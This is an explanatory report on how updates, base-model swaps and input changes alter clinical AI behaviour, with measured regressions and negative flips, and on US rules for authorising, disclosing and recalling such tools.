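Heidi's head of security replied that nobody was harmed, that users can manipulate any general-purpose language model in this way, and that the company had identified the weakness and its fixes before Mindgard made contact. Health New Zealand called it a minor issue confined to one test session. Australian media reported that the country's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, was reviewing the tool. The replies are fair about harm, since a user had to set out to break the tool. But the episode shows how much of a scribe's behaviour depends on a few lines of text, which a vendor can edit for all its customers at once without changing the version number of the product or the base model.

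A model that answers from retrieved documents can give different answers when those documents change. For example, its next answer about a drug may be different after a pharmacist replaces the dosing protocol in the hospital's library. Hospital staff make most of these changes during ordinary work, although a vendor may maintain the library for a product that draws on published guidelines. The model's version number does not reflect changes to the library, so the hospital has to track them by the documents' dates.

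A vendor can also replace the base model under its product. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes a common practice in which a developer changes the model name or address in an existing system, leaves the prompt as it was, and assumes that the newer model will keep the old one's abilities. The study tested models that judge search results, a task far from clinical work, and in all six model families it found many individual cases where the newer model did worse. A hospital that sees only the product's version may not find out that the base model's version has changed.

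When a vendor's software calls a base model by an alias, the supplier can point that alias to a new model without the vendor editing anything. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. According to Google's documentation, its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. A vendor can sometimes detect the change if its software records the version information returned with each answer.

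The way a model is run can change even when its name is pinned. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs an open model, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Lower precision can change some answers, as can faults in serving. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults that Anthropic reported in 2025 after they had degraded its Claude models. One misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, and customers saw no change in the interface they were calling.

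People can change a model's input feed without thinking about the model. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, lists new analysers, analytical methods, reference intervals and report formats among the local changes that can make an earlier evaluation less valid. It separates them from vendor updates because they may need different monitoring. A laboratory manager who changes the units of a blood test can alter a risk score for every patient who has that test. The model's version number stays the same, and the vendor may never learn of the change.

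### Why rules for patches fit badly

When a manufacturer patches software, it describes the fault, changes the code responsible, and tests whether the fault is gone and everything else works as before. The hospital can then check the patch with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pacemaker still accepts unauthorised commands. There is rarely such a question for a behavioural update. It is meant to make the model perform better on average, and nobody can require everything else to stay the same, because the purpose of the update is to change outputs.

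Patch procedures also tend to sort changes by whether they touch code. CrowdStrike classed the file that crashed millions of computers as configuration data, and a hospital that sorts changes this way would class a threshold or a prompt the same way. The person who approves patches usually works in IT and can tell whether the program still runs, but does not have the data or clinical training to judge whether it now misses different patients.

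Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. The old version of a model detects 900 of them and the new one 920, so the vendor reports that sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model detects, has risen from 90% to 92%. The new version detects 60 of the 100 patients the old one missed, but misses 40 of the 900 the old one detected. Those 40 are *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and they make up half of the 80 patients the new version misses.

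This cannot be determined from the vendor's two percentages. The new version would detect 920 patients whether it found 20 of those the old version missed and lost none, or found all 100 and lost 80. Someone has to run both versions on the same patients and compare the results case by case.

A hospital choosing between the two versions with no history of using either has no reason to count the 40 for more than the 60, because a missed diagnosis is equally bad whichever version misses it, and detecting 20 more patients is a gain. This argument is weaker for a hospital that already uses the old version, because its staff have learned when to rely on the model and may have stopped checking those cases themselves. The average also doesn't show whether the 40 have something in common, such as an age group or a missing test.

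### When the losses fall on one group

In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update that had this effect on a risk model for emergency patients. They used records of 78,475 visits to one American emergency department to predict, three hours after arrival, which patients would be admitted to hospital. The original model used data from triage and bedside monitors. The update added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have. For comparison, the team also retrained the original model on the same newer data without the laboratory results.

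Each model then flagged the 20% of visits with the highest risk. The updated model caught more of the admitted patients overall, but only 4.2% of those without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, with 100,000 stays, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The same pattern held when the models flagged anywhere from 5% to 50% of visits, and in every patient group the team checked, although the updated model's measured calibration was better.

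The list has a fixed length, so when one patient's score rises enough to join it, another patient drops off. Sicker patients were more likely to have had tests, so a model can probably learn to treat missing results as a mild sign of health. That is reasonable on average but dangerous for a sick patient who hasn't had blood drawn yet.

The order among untested patients can change too, even though the update brings no new information about any of them. In a linear model with laboratory results, the score is

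score = w·x + a·h + v·(h × z) + b

where *x* stands for the original measurements, *h* is 1 for a patient with laboratory results and 0 for one without, *z* stands for the results, and *w*, *a*, *v* and *b* are numbers fixed in training. For a patient without results, *h* is 0 and the score shrinks to w·x + b. Two such patients can therefore swap places only because *w* has changed. Training estimates *w* and *v* together, so if a blood test carries some of the same information as heart rate, heart rate can lose weight. The model then gives an untested patient's heart rate less weight and puts nothing in its place. Siddappa and colleagues found this extra reshuffling in linear models but not in tree-based ones, while untested patients dropped off the alert lists with both.

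Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored most or all of the lost detections at both hospitals, with almost no loss for other patients. But using this fix requires knowing that the problem exists, and a report of overall accuracy would have shown only an improvement. The experiments used past records and no hospital installed the update, so they show what such an update can do but not how often this happens in practice.

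### Flips are hard to predict

If a hospital could predict which cases an update would get wrong, it could send those cases to a person or to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict this in language models whose weights are public. They define the *negative flip rate* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%, in the example above. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of coding problems, each update got wrong between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had got right.

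The new model's confidence was the best warning sign of a flip on multiple-choice questions, but mainly when the researchers already knew that the old answer was correct. They scored each warning sign by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that did not flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the larger multiple-choice test, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 with that knowledge and 0.59 to 0.63 without it, and a hospital would not know whether the old answer was correct for a new patient.

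Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three updates they discuss in detail, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. They tested fairly small models on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so the rates do not transfer to medicine, but there is no apparent reason to expect flips to be easier to predict for clinical questions.

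Flips also mean that rolling back an update can introduce new errors. In the example with 1,000 patients, a hospital that restores the old version again detects the 40 patients the new version missed, but it misses the other 60, or 6.5% of the patients whom the new version detects. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports the same asymmetry for real models, where undoing a successful upgrade could break more individual cases than the upgrade had.

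### Same threshold, more alerts

An update can cause trouble even if it ranks every patient as before. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients and a model that raises an alert at a score of 0.30 or higher. Under the old version, 50 patients score at least 0.30 and another 30 score between 0.25 and 0.30. The new version keeps the order but gives higher scores, so an old 0.25 becomes 0.30. If nobody changes the threshold, the hospital now has 80 alerts instead of 50.

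If 10 of the original 50 patients were deteriorating, and 2 of the additional 30, nurses have 60% more alerts to answer and the share that are useful falls from 20% to 15%. The vendor can truthfully report that the model's ability to tell sick patients from well ones has not changed, because that depends only on how the scores rank patients. Raising the threshold to 0.36 would restore the original 50 alerts, but someone in the hospital would have to know that the scores have moved and have permission to change the threshold.

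### What updates do to users' trust

Concern about updates that upset users' expectations predates current language models. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

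The researchers tested the idea with paid online workers in a game. An AI adviser suggested whether an object was defective, and the worker either accepted the suggestion or worked out the answer for no reward. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so workers could earn more by learning which objects the adviser got wrong. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects where workers had learned to trust the adviser, they did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate version. They did better when the update introduced no new errors.

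Players learned after every round of the game whether they had been right. Clinicians often find out much later, or never, whether an alert was correct, so they would probably take longer to adjust. Unlike the players, though, they can weigh the model's advice against their own medical knowledge.

Bansal and colleagues also proposed a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version keeps. It equals 1 minus the negative flip rate. One model that predicted deaths in hospital scored only 0.40, although its overall performance had improved. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers trained the old version on 200 patients and the new one on 5,000, and few hospitals would have deployed the old one.

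The score also depends on where the threshold sits, which is awkward for models that only rank patients. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) instead compares pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. It takes the pairs that the old version ordered correctly and measures the share that the new version still orders correctly, a figure few hospitals will see unless they ask for it. Training a mortality model with this measure in mind raised it by 0.019 without making the model worse at its task. The gain is small, but it shows that developers can look for updates that disturb users less without giving up accuracy.

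### What suppliers disclose

A hospital can prepare for a behavioural update only if it learns of one. The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall released in August 2026, measures how much the suppliers of general-purpose models make public. Its 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, cover topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations. One person scored nine suppliers using public documents and ordinary customer access, and recorded the source and supporting passage for each score. The second author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. For questions on which every supplier scored zero, they searched for counterexamples.

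The average was 16.4 points. Suppliers did well on naming versions and publishing test results, and badly on connecting the two.

| What the supplier does | Suppliers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Keeps a public change log | 8 |
| Publishes safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documents a version name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 |
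| Names the exact version that its safety evaluation tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

The change logs mostly covered launches and prices. Only three suppliers received credit for describing how the behaviour of existing versions had changed, and two for flagging safety-relevant changes. None of the seven suppliers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running, so when clinicians use a public chatbot on their own initiative, the hospital cannot determine afterwards which model gave an answer.

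The zero in the last row reflects a strict standard. A supplier may well be serving the model it tested, but an outsider has to take its word for it. Better proof is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a *hash*, a code computed from its contents, which lets a customer confirm later that the version is the same.

Nobody independently scored the suppliers a second time, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. The scorecard covers disclosure at one point in time and does not measure how often suppliers change their models silently. Large customers may also receive information under contract that the public does not see. None of the nine suppliers is scored as a clinical vendor. A vendor that pins its base model and records every prompt change could give a hospital a good account of those changes even if its supplier scored low, but it cannot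 pass on information that the supplier never gives it.

### Clinical tasks across versions

There is still little direct evidence on how clinical performance changes between language-model versions. The most informative figures come from *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 321 follow-up calls from a heart-imaging trial at one Chinese hospital. The model had to decide, among other things, whether the patient had died, been admitted to hospital or undergone surgery. Three professionals had set the reference answers. The team ran the test in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.

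| Measure | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

*Specificity* is the share of cases without an event that the model labels correctly. Between the first two dates, the share of these cases that the model wrongly flagged roughly doubled, from 9.2% to 19.2%. By the last date it had dropped to 2.5%, but the model was now missing 8.3% of real events instead of 3.9%. Overall agreement differed by only 0.2 points between 2023 and 2025, so that measure alone would not have shown that the model had become much less likely to answer yes.

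Shi and colleagues were comparing GPT-4 with their own model, so they had some stake in finding GPT-4 unstable. The calls also come from a single centre, and the task was research follow-up, where a wrong label does less harm than in treatment. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such large changes in specificity.

Medical examination scores changed less between versions. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of two models on the same 600 questions from China's medical licensing examination. DeepSeek went from 552 correct answers with R1 to 546 with V3.2, and ChatGPT from 523 with 4o to 536 with 5.2. Neither change was statistically significant. Errors that two senior clinicians rated as high-risk went from 31 to 32 for DeepSeek and from 50 to 42 for ChatGPT.

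These totals don't show how many answers changed between right and wrong. DeepSeek's older version got 48 questions wrong, so the newer one could have missed between 6 and 54 questions that the older one got right. For ChatGPT, the range is 0 to 64. Wang and colleagues report no question-by-question comparison, so stable totals are not evidence that a doctor would get the same answer as before.

Where researchers did follow individual cases, some answers moved closer to the guidelines and others moved further away. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (2026) compares chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 with their answers in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, and a chatbot can give two different answers to the same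 question on the same day, so not every change came from an update.

*AI in respiratory care* (2026) put the same questions to six models on seven consecutive days and found no significant trend in accuracy or quality. Gemini 3, the least accurate on the yes-or-no questions, answered between 51 and 56 of the 60 correctly each day. Random variation in the totals can therefore be quite small, which makes it a poor explanation for swings like those in GPT-4's specificity. However, a hospital can infer very little about the next year from a week without visible change.

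*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) found that later releases generally had better average scores, but models released in the same period differed so much that the study advises against treating a recent release date as a sign of clinical quality. It suggests that hospitals freeze a version and evaluate again before upgrading. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) found different scores for two releases that shared the name Claude 3.5, from July and October 2024.

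Published evidence is also weaker when different versions of a model share a name. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objects to a review of language models in mental health care that pooled studies spanning more than three years. During that time, "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved in materially different ways. A vendor that cites such a pooled result for its product may be citing the performance of models that are no longer running.

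### Frozen models decay too

A hospital that pins a good version of a model and declines every update will still see the model's performance change, without any announcement from the vendor. This happens because patients, treatments and record-keeping change while the model does not, so it gradually fits them less well.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) measured this decay in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They trained models on patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients, up to 2017–2019. The sepsis model declined most, with its AUROC falling by up to 0.090. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant about one more missed case than in 2008–2010. Predictions of long stays also declined noticeably, while predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator declined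 less.

Models trained on patients up to 2016 performed better on the latest patients than those trained only on the earliest, with an AUROC as much as 0.049 higher. Training methods designed to make a model resist change over time did not work better than ordinary training. So developers cannot, at least with these methods, expect a model to last without updates.

This is strong evidence against leaving a sepsis model unchanged for a decade, but it does little to support installing every update on the day it appears. If the decline of 0.090 over nine years were steady, it would be about 0.01 a year, and a hospital that spent three months checking an update would lose almost nothing. By contrast, the simulated emergency department update cut detections among untested patients by more than three-quarters as soon as it took effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different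 things in different patients, but the difference in speed is large.

The decline may not be steady, though. A new record system or laboratory method can change a model's inputs overnight, and waiting is then risky. A frozen language model also becomes outdated when guidelines change. In the thyroid comparison, only some of the chatbots had incorporated 2023 guidelines by the spring of 2025. A hospital can partly address this by adding the new guideline to the documents the model retrieves, without changing its weights, but this also changes the model's behaviour, so someone should check it.

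Pinning a version therefore makes sense as long as the hospital keeps comparing the model's outputs with patient outcomes. Without those comparisons, the hospital cannot know when keeping the old version has become riskier than replacing it.

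## Who may authorise a change or order a stop in the United States

The rules for changing or stopping a clinical AI model depend on whether US law counts it as a medical device. If it is a device, the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before making a significant change, and the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it. If it is not, no federal agency approves changes, and the vendor is limited mainly by its contracts.

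### Whether the tool is a medical device

In December 2016, Congress excluded some *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals decide on a patient's care, from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains the four conditions a tool must meet to be excluded. It must not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart monitor's trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

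The condition on images makes nearly every model that reads scans a device. Under the condition on independent review, the FDA also treats software that raises urgent alerts, such as those for sepsis or stroke, as a device, because it thinks a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasons. The Epic Sepsis Model appears to fit that description. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration is also a device, according to the guidance text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy.

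FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a 2022 version that critics thought imposed conditions Congress had not. The main change concerns tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks these tools fail the condition on directing decisions, but it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same approach. Such a tool is still legally a device, so the FDA could change this policy without Congress.

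Faruq and Deoras illustrate the policy with pairs of similar tools.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same information |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
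| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

A vendor could turn many of the tools on the left into those on the right with an update. For example, if it shortened a risk score's prediction period to 24 hours, the product would need FDA authorisation, even though the hospital might see the same kind of number on the same screen. A hospital should therefore recheck a tool's legal status after a major update, even if it was clear at purchase.

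Some tools, such as the Wisconsin opioid screening model, are hard to classify. The model reads clinicians' notes, and the consultation it recommends is usually less urgent than treatment for sepsis. But a neural network's score alone gives a clinician little to review. To let clinicians review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the tool, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. The regulatory status of such a model would probably depend on how much of this the alert or its documentation provides.

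Guidance does not bind vendors or the FDA. A vendor that disagrees with the agency can sell its tool without authorisation and risk enforcement later, so a product on the market is not necessarily exempt. A hospital can ask the vendor for the FDA authorisation number and, if there is none, ask why.

When a tool is not a device, the FDA does not review it before sale, the vendor does not have to file anything with the FDA when it retrains the model, and the device recall rules do not apply. The hospital has to decide for itself whether a new version is good enough, and use its contract to secure the evidence and the right to refuse the update. The same is largely true when the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules. Tools whose advice a clinician has time to check therefore get the least outside supervision, which is reasonable as long as clinicians check that advice.

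### When a change to a device needs a new submission

A manufacturer can get a device authorised in three main ways. Most AI devices go through a *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. *De Novo* review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and *premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices.

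After authorisation, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for a change that affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change meets this test. If it decides the change does not, it documents the change in its own quality records and, for a device with premarket approval, also includes it in a periodic report to the FDA. The hospital has no part in this decision and usually does not see the records.

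Security patches seldom meet this test. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes to devices with a 510(k), a change that only returns the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared does not meet it either. Retraining is different because it is usually meant to change the model's clinical performance. The test concerns the effect of the change, so it applies even if the program code stays the same.

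A device built on another company's base model is harder to manage under this rule. If the product calls the model through an alias, the supplier can replace the model before the manufacturer decides whether the replacement needs a submission. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device, so it needs a pinned version, or its own copy of the weights, to make that decision before the model changes.

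### What goes into a PCCP

Repeated submissions are poorly suited to a model that the manufacturer expects to retrain every few months. Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section is the legal basis for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which let manufacturers make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each one. It also applies to devices that do not use AI.

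FDA's current recommendations for AI devices are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has to describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission. The December 2024 version listed the same three parts of a plan, and Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces the FDA's explanation of each.

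The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends limiting these to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and giving a reason and expected frequency for each. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, adding a limited new input such as age, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered. The device must keep its intended use and, in general, the patients and conditions for which the FDA authorised it.

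The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, then retrain, test and release the model for each change. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which helps catch a series of small declines that would each look acceptable alone. However, a criterion based on average accuracy would not reveal negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

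The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a law-firm review of the 2024 text, the assessment covers unintended bias, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans, and the FDA has authorised a plan to add scanners from another company. The manufacturer collects scans from those scanners at several hospitals, retrains the model, and tests it on scans not used in training. If the new version meets the criteria in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

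A change has to be on the plan's list, and the manufacturer has to follow the agreed method. Using the software to estimate the risk of a heart attack from the same scans would need a new submission, because that is a new intended use. The scanner change would probably need one too if the plan promised test data from several hospitals and the manufacturer used data from only one. If the manufacturer departs from the plan and releases a significant change without a new authorisation, the device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to order its seizure or issue an injunction.

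### Automatic releases, local versions and failed tests

The manufacturer has to state in its plan whether each change will be implemented automatically by software or manually, with a person taking part. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, including models that keep learning while in use, but it treats them as more complex and suggests limits on how far they can go. A change counts as manual if an employee of the manufacturer reviews the new version and presses a button to release it, so a manual change does not necessarily need a hospital's approval.

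A plan must also say whether a change is *global*, the same on every copy of the device, or *local*, adapted to a particular hospital or patient. For local changes, the manufacturer explains which conditions justify the difference. Local adaptation could correct a model that overestimates risk at one hospital. But two hospitals with the same product may then be using different models, so good results at one are weaker evidence about the other.

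If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. Baumhardt describes an exception for failures that the manufacturer can resolve. If an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan, the manufacturer can test again. This makes sense when, for example, someone mislabelled the test images, but it leaves the manufacturer judging its own failure. A hospital that wants to know how often an update failed before it passed will have to ask the manufacturer.

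An update can pass its tests and still work poorly in practice. The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers include their plans for monitoring devices after sale, and section 515C lets the FDA require notice if a device does not function as intended under the plan. Once users have been notified, someone still has to correct, roll back or disable the model.

When a manufacturer seeks a 510(k) by comparing its device with one that has a plan, the FDA requires the comparison to use the version from before the planned changes, unless it has since cleared the changed version in another submission. Otherwise, a series of updates that the FDA never reviewed individually could become the standard for the next product.

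### What a PCCP gives the hospital

A hospital can learn about changes made under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) from the device's labelling. The FDA wants the labelling to explain that the device uses machine learning, has an authorised plan, and may receive updates that alter its performance, inputs or use. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should update the labelling to describe each one, the data behind it, the device's current performance, and how the manufacturer will inform users. A version history is one way to do this.

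The FDA also recommends that public summaries of its decisions describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance each change must reach, so a hospital can learn before purchase which kinds of update to expect. Useful detail may vary between products, because these are only recommendations and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. Much of the information also covers updates already in effect, which is too late for a hospital that wants to test a version before using it on patients.

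A PCCP gives the hospital no right to refuse an update. Section 515C exempts the manufacturer from a filing with the FDA and does not require the customer's consent to the change. FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), cannot add such a right because it includes the agency's standard notice that it creates no rights for anyone. Whether the hospital can delay a version in practice depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows.

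The hospital also has no veto when the manufacturer lacks a PCCP. The manufacturer may need to return to the FDA before each significant change, which slows updates, but once the FDA clears the new version, the manufacturer can release it to every customer. With or without a PCCP, the FDA judges whether the device is safe and effective for its intended patients in general and does not check how the version performs at each hospital.

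### When the hospital changes the device itself

Hospitals can adjust a device within the limits its manufacturer sets. If the manufacturer offers thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, for instance, choosing 0.30 is ordinary use and does not alter the device that the FDA authorised. The hospital may still need to check how many alerts the new setting produces.

A hospital that retrains the model, replaces its weights, or bypasses a fixed limit to set a threshold the manufacturer does not allow becomes a remanufacturer if the change is significant. Its obligations can then include a quality system, complaint records and its own submission to the FDA. Good intentions and better local accuracy do not remove these obligations, although they may influence whether the FDA acts.

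Under the rule, whether a change needs a new submission can depend on who makes it. A manufacturer with an authorised plan for local adaptation can retrain its model for one hospital without a new submission, but the hospital may need one to do the same. There is good reason for this because the FDA has reviewed the manufacturer's method and not the hospital's. But the hospital may have better data on its own patients, so it will often be most practical for the manufacturer to make the change using those data.

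Changes to the surrounding systems, such as new units for a blood test, are harder to classify. They look more like use outside the manufacturer's instructions than remanufacturing, but they can harm patients just as badly. The hospital does not need the FDA's permission to disable a device it no longer trusts.

### Corrections, removals and recalls

When a manufacturer finds a fault, it can *correct* the device where it is or *remove* it for repair or disposal. FDA regulations require it to report either action within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. It must still keep records of corrections and removals that it does not have to report.

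The FDA considers a correction or removal a *recall* if the product violates the law in a way that could justify legal action. Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the company starts them without a formal order. The agency then assigns a class, from I (serious harm or death is reasonably likely) to III (harm is unlikely).

A recall can take place entirely through a software update. Abbott's 2017 pacemaker firmware update was a recall, even though the pacemakers stayed in patients' bodies. If a model runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor could finish the correction before the hospital has read the notice. Hospital staff have to read the notice to find out whether to disable the model, accept a new version or follow new instructions, because "recall" can mean any of these.

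A change that only improves a device already working as authorised is an enhancement, not a recall. This distinction is hard to apply to AI models. If retraining raises a model's sensitivity from 90% to 92%, the manufacturer can present the update as an improvement. But if the model was authorised at 94% and had fallen to 90%, the same update might be a correction. The hospital would get a formal notice about a recall, but perhaps only a line in the release notes about an enhancement.

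The FDA can order a stop if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. Its first order requires the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. After giving the company an opportunity for a hearing, the FDA can require a recall. The law prevents the agency from recalling a device from hospitals if removing it would create a greater health risk than leaving it in use. This limit could apply to a model that has replaced some of the staff who once did its work.

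The agency seldom uses this power because companies usually act voluntarily first. For a cloud model, the manufacturer can carry out the order by shutting down the service. If the software runs on a hospital's server, hospital staff may have to shut it down.

Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Within 10 working days of learning of the event, they must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. This depends on staff recognising that the device may have been involved. A pump that gives ten times the intended dose is easy to suspect, but staff may attribute a missed cancer to a difficult scan without considering that the model changed the week before.

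### How often the FDA's records show recalls of AI devices

A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised through November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by a delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation.

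The early recalls suggest that hospitals should watch a new device especially closely in its first year. But the 43% figure may exaggerate how quickly problems appear over a product's whole life, because many of the devices were fairly new, and a device authorised only a year earlier cannot yet have had a late recall.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and the study's lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, said that the vast majority of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. The lack of trials may not have caused the recalls, since the devices may also have differed in type, age and number of users. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that FDA authorisation alone shows that a model works in practice.

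The study provides much less evidence about how often AI updates go wrong. A recall of an AI-enabled scanner can concern a mechanical part, and the figures do not show how many faults were introduced by updates. They also exclude models that became less accurate without anyone reporting it. The 6% is the share of devices with recognised problems, and the share of models that have become worse could be higher or lower.

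### Disclosure inside certified health records

ONC's HTI-1 rule requires health record vendors to disclose information about AI models, including many that are not medical devices. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives December 31, 2024 as the deadline. The required information, often called a *model card*, includes the tool's developer, funding source, intended use, the uses it is not meant for, and descriptions of its training and test data.

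Two items on the card are especially relevant to updates: the date of release and of any revision, and how the developer maintains and updates the tool, which Healthcare Dive mentions. A hospital could use the revision date to check whether a sudden rise in alerts followed a new version. The rule did not require the vendor to get the hospital's consent to an update or offer the old version.

ONC then proposed to remove the model card requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revised seven more, together nearly 70% of the existing requirements according to Holland & Knight (2026). Public comments closed on February 27, 2026. ONC has since finalized the rule, and the model card requirement ends when the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026.

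ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the criteria the agency wanted to remove or reduce as well established in the market, duplicative of other requirements, or obstacles to innovation. For model cards, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The administration also presented the wider changes as a way to keep the United States competitive, according to Digital Health Insights.

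Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the few of their kind. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* says they were meant to show health care organisations how developers had built, trained and validated their tools. A hospital that buys a predictive tool from its record vendor has few other ways to get this information unless the vendor volunteers it or the contract requires it.

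ONC is right that a model card cannot show whether a tool works on a hospital's own patients, and a card that nobody reads does little good. But ONC made its proposal only about a year after the compliance deadline, so the lack of demonstrated benefit is weak evidence that the cards have none. The duplication argument is also stronger for devices, whose labelling the FDA regulates, than for tools outside the FDA's supervision, which are the ones hospitals most need vendor information about.

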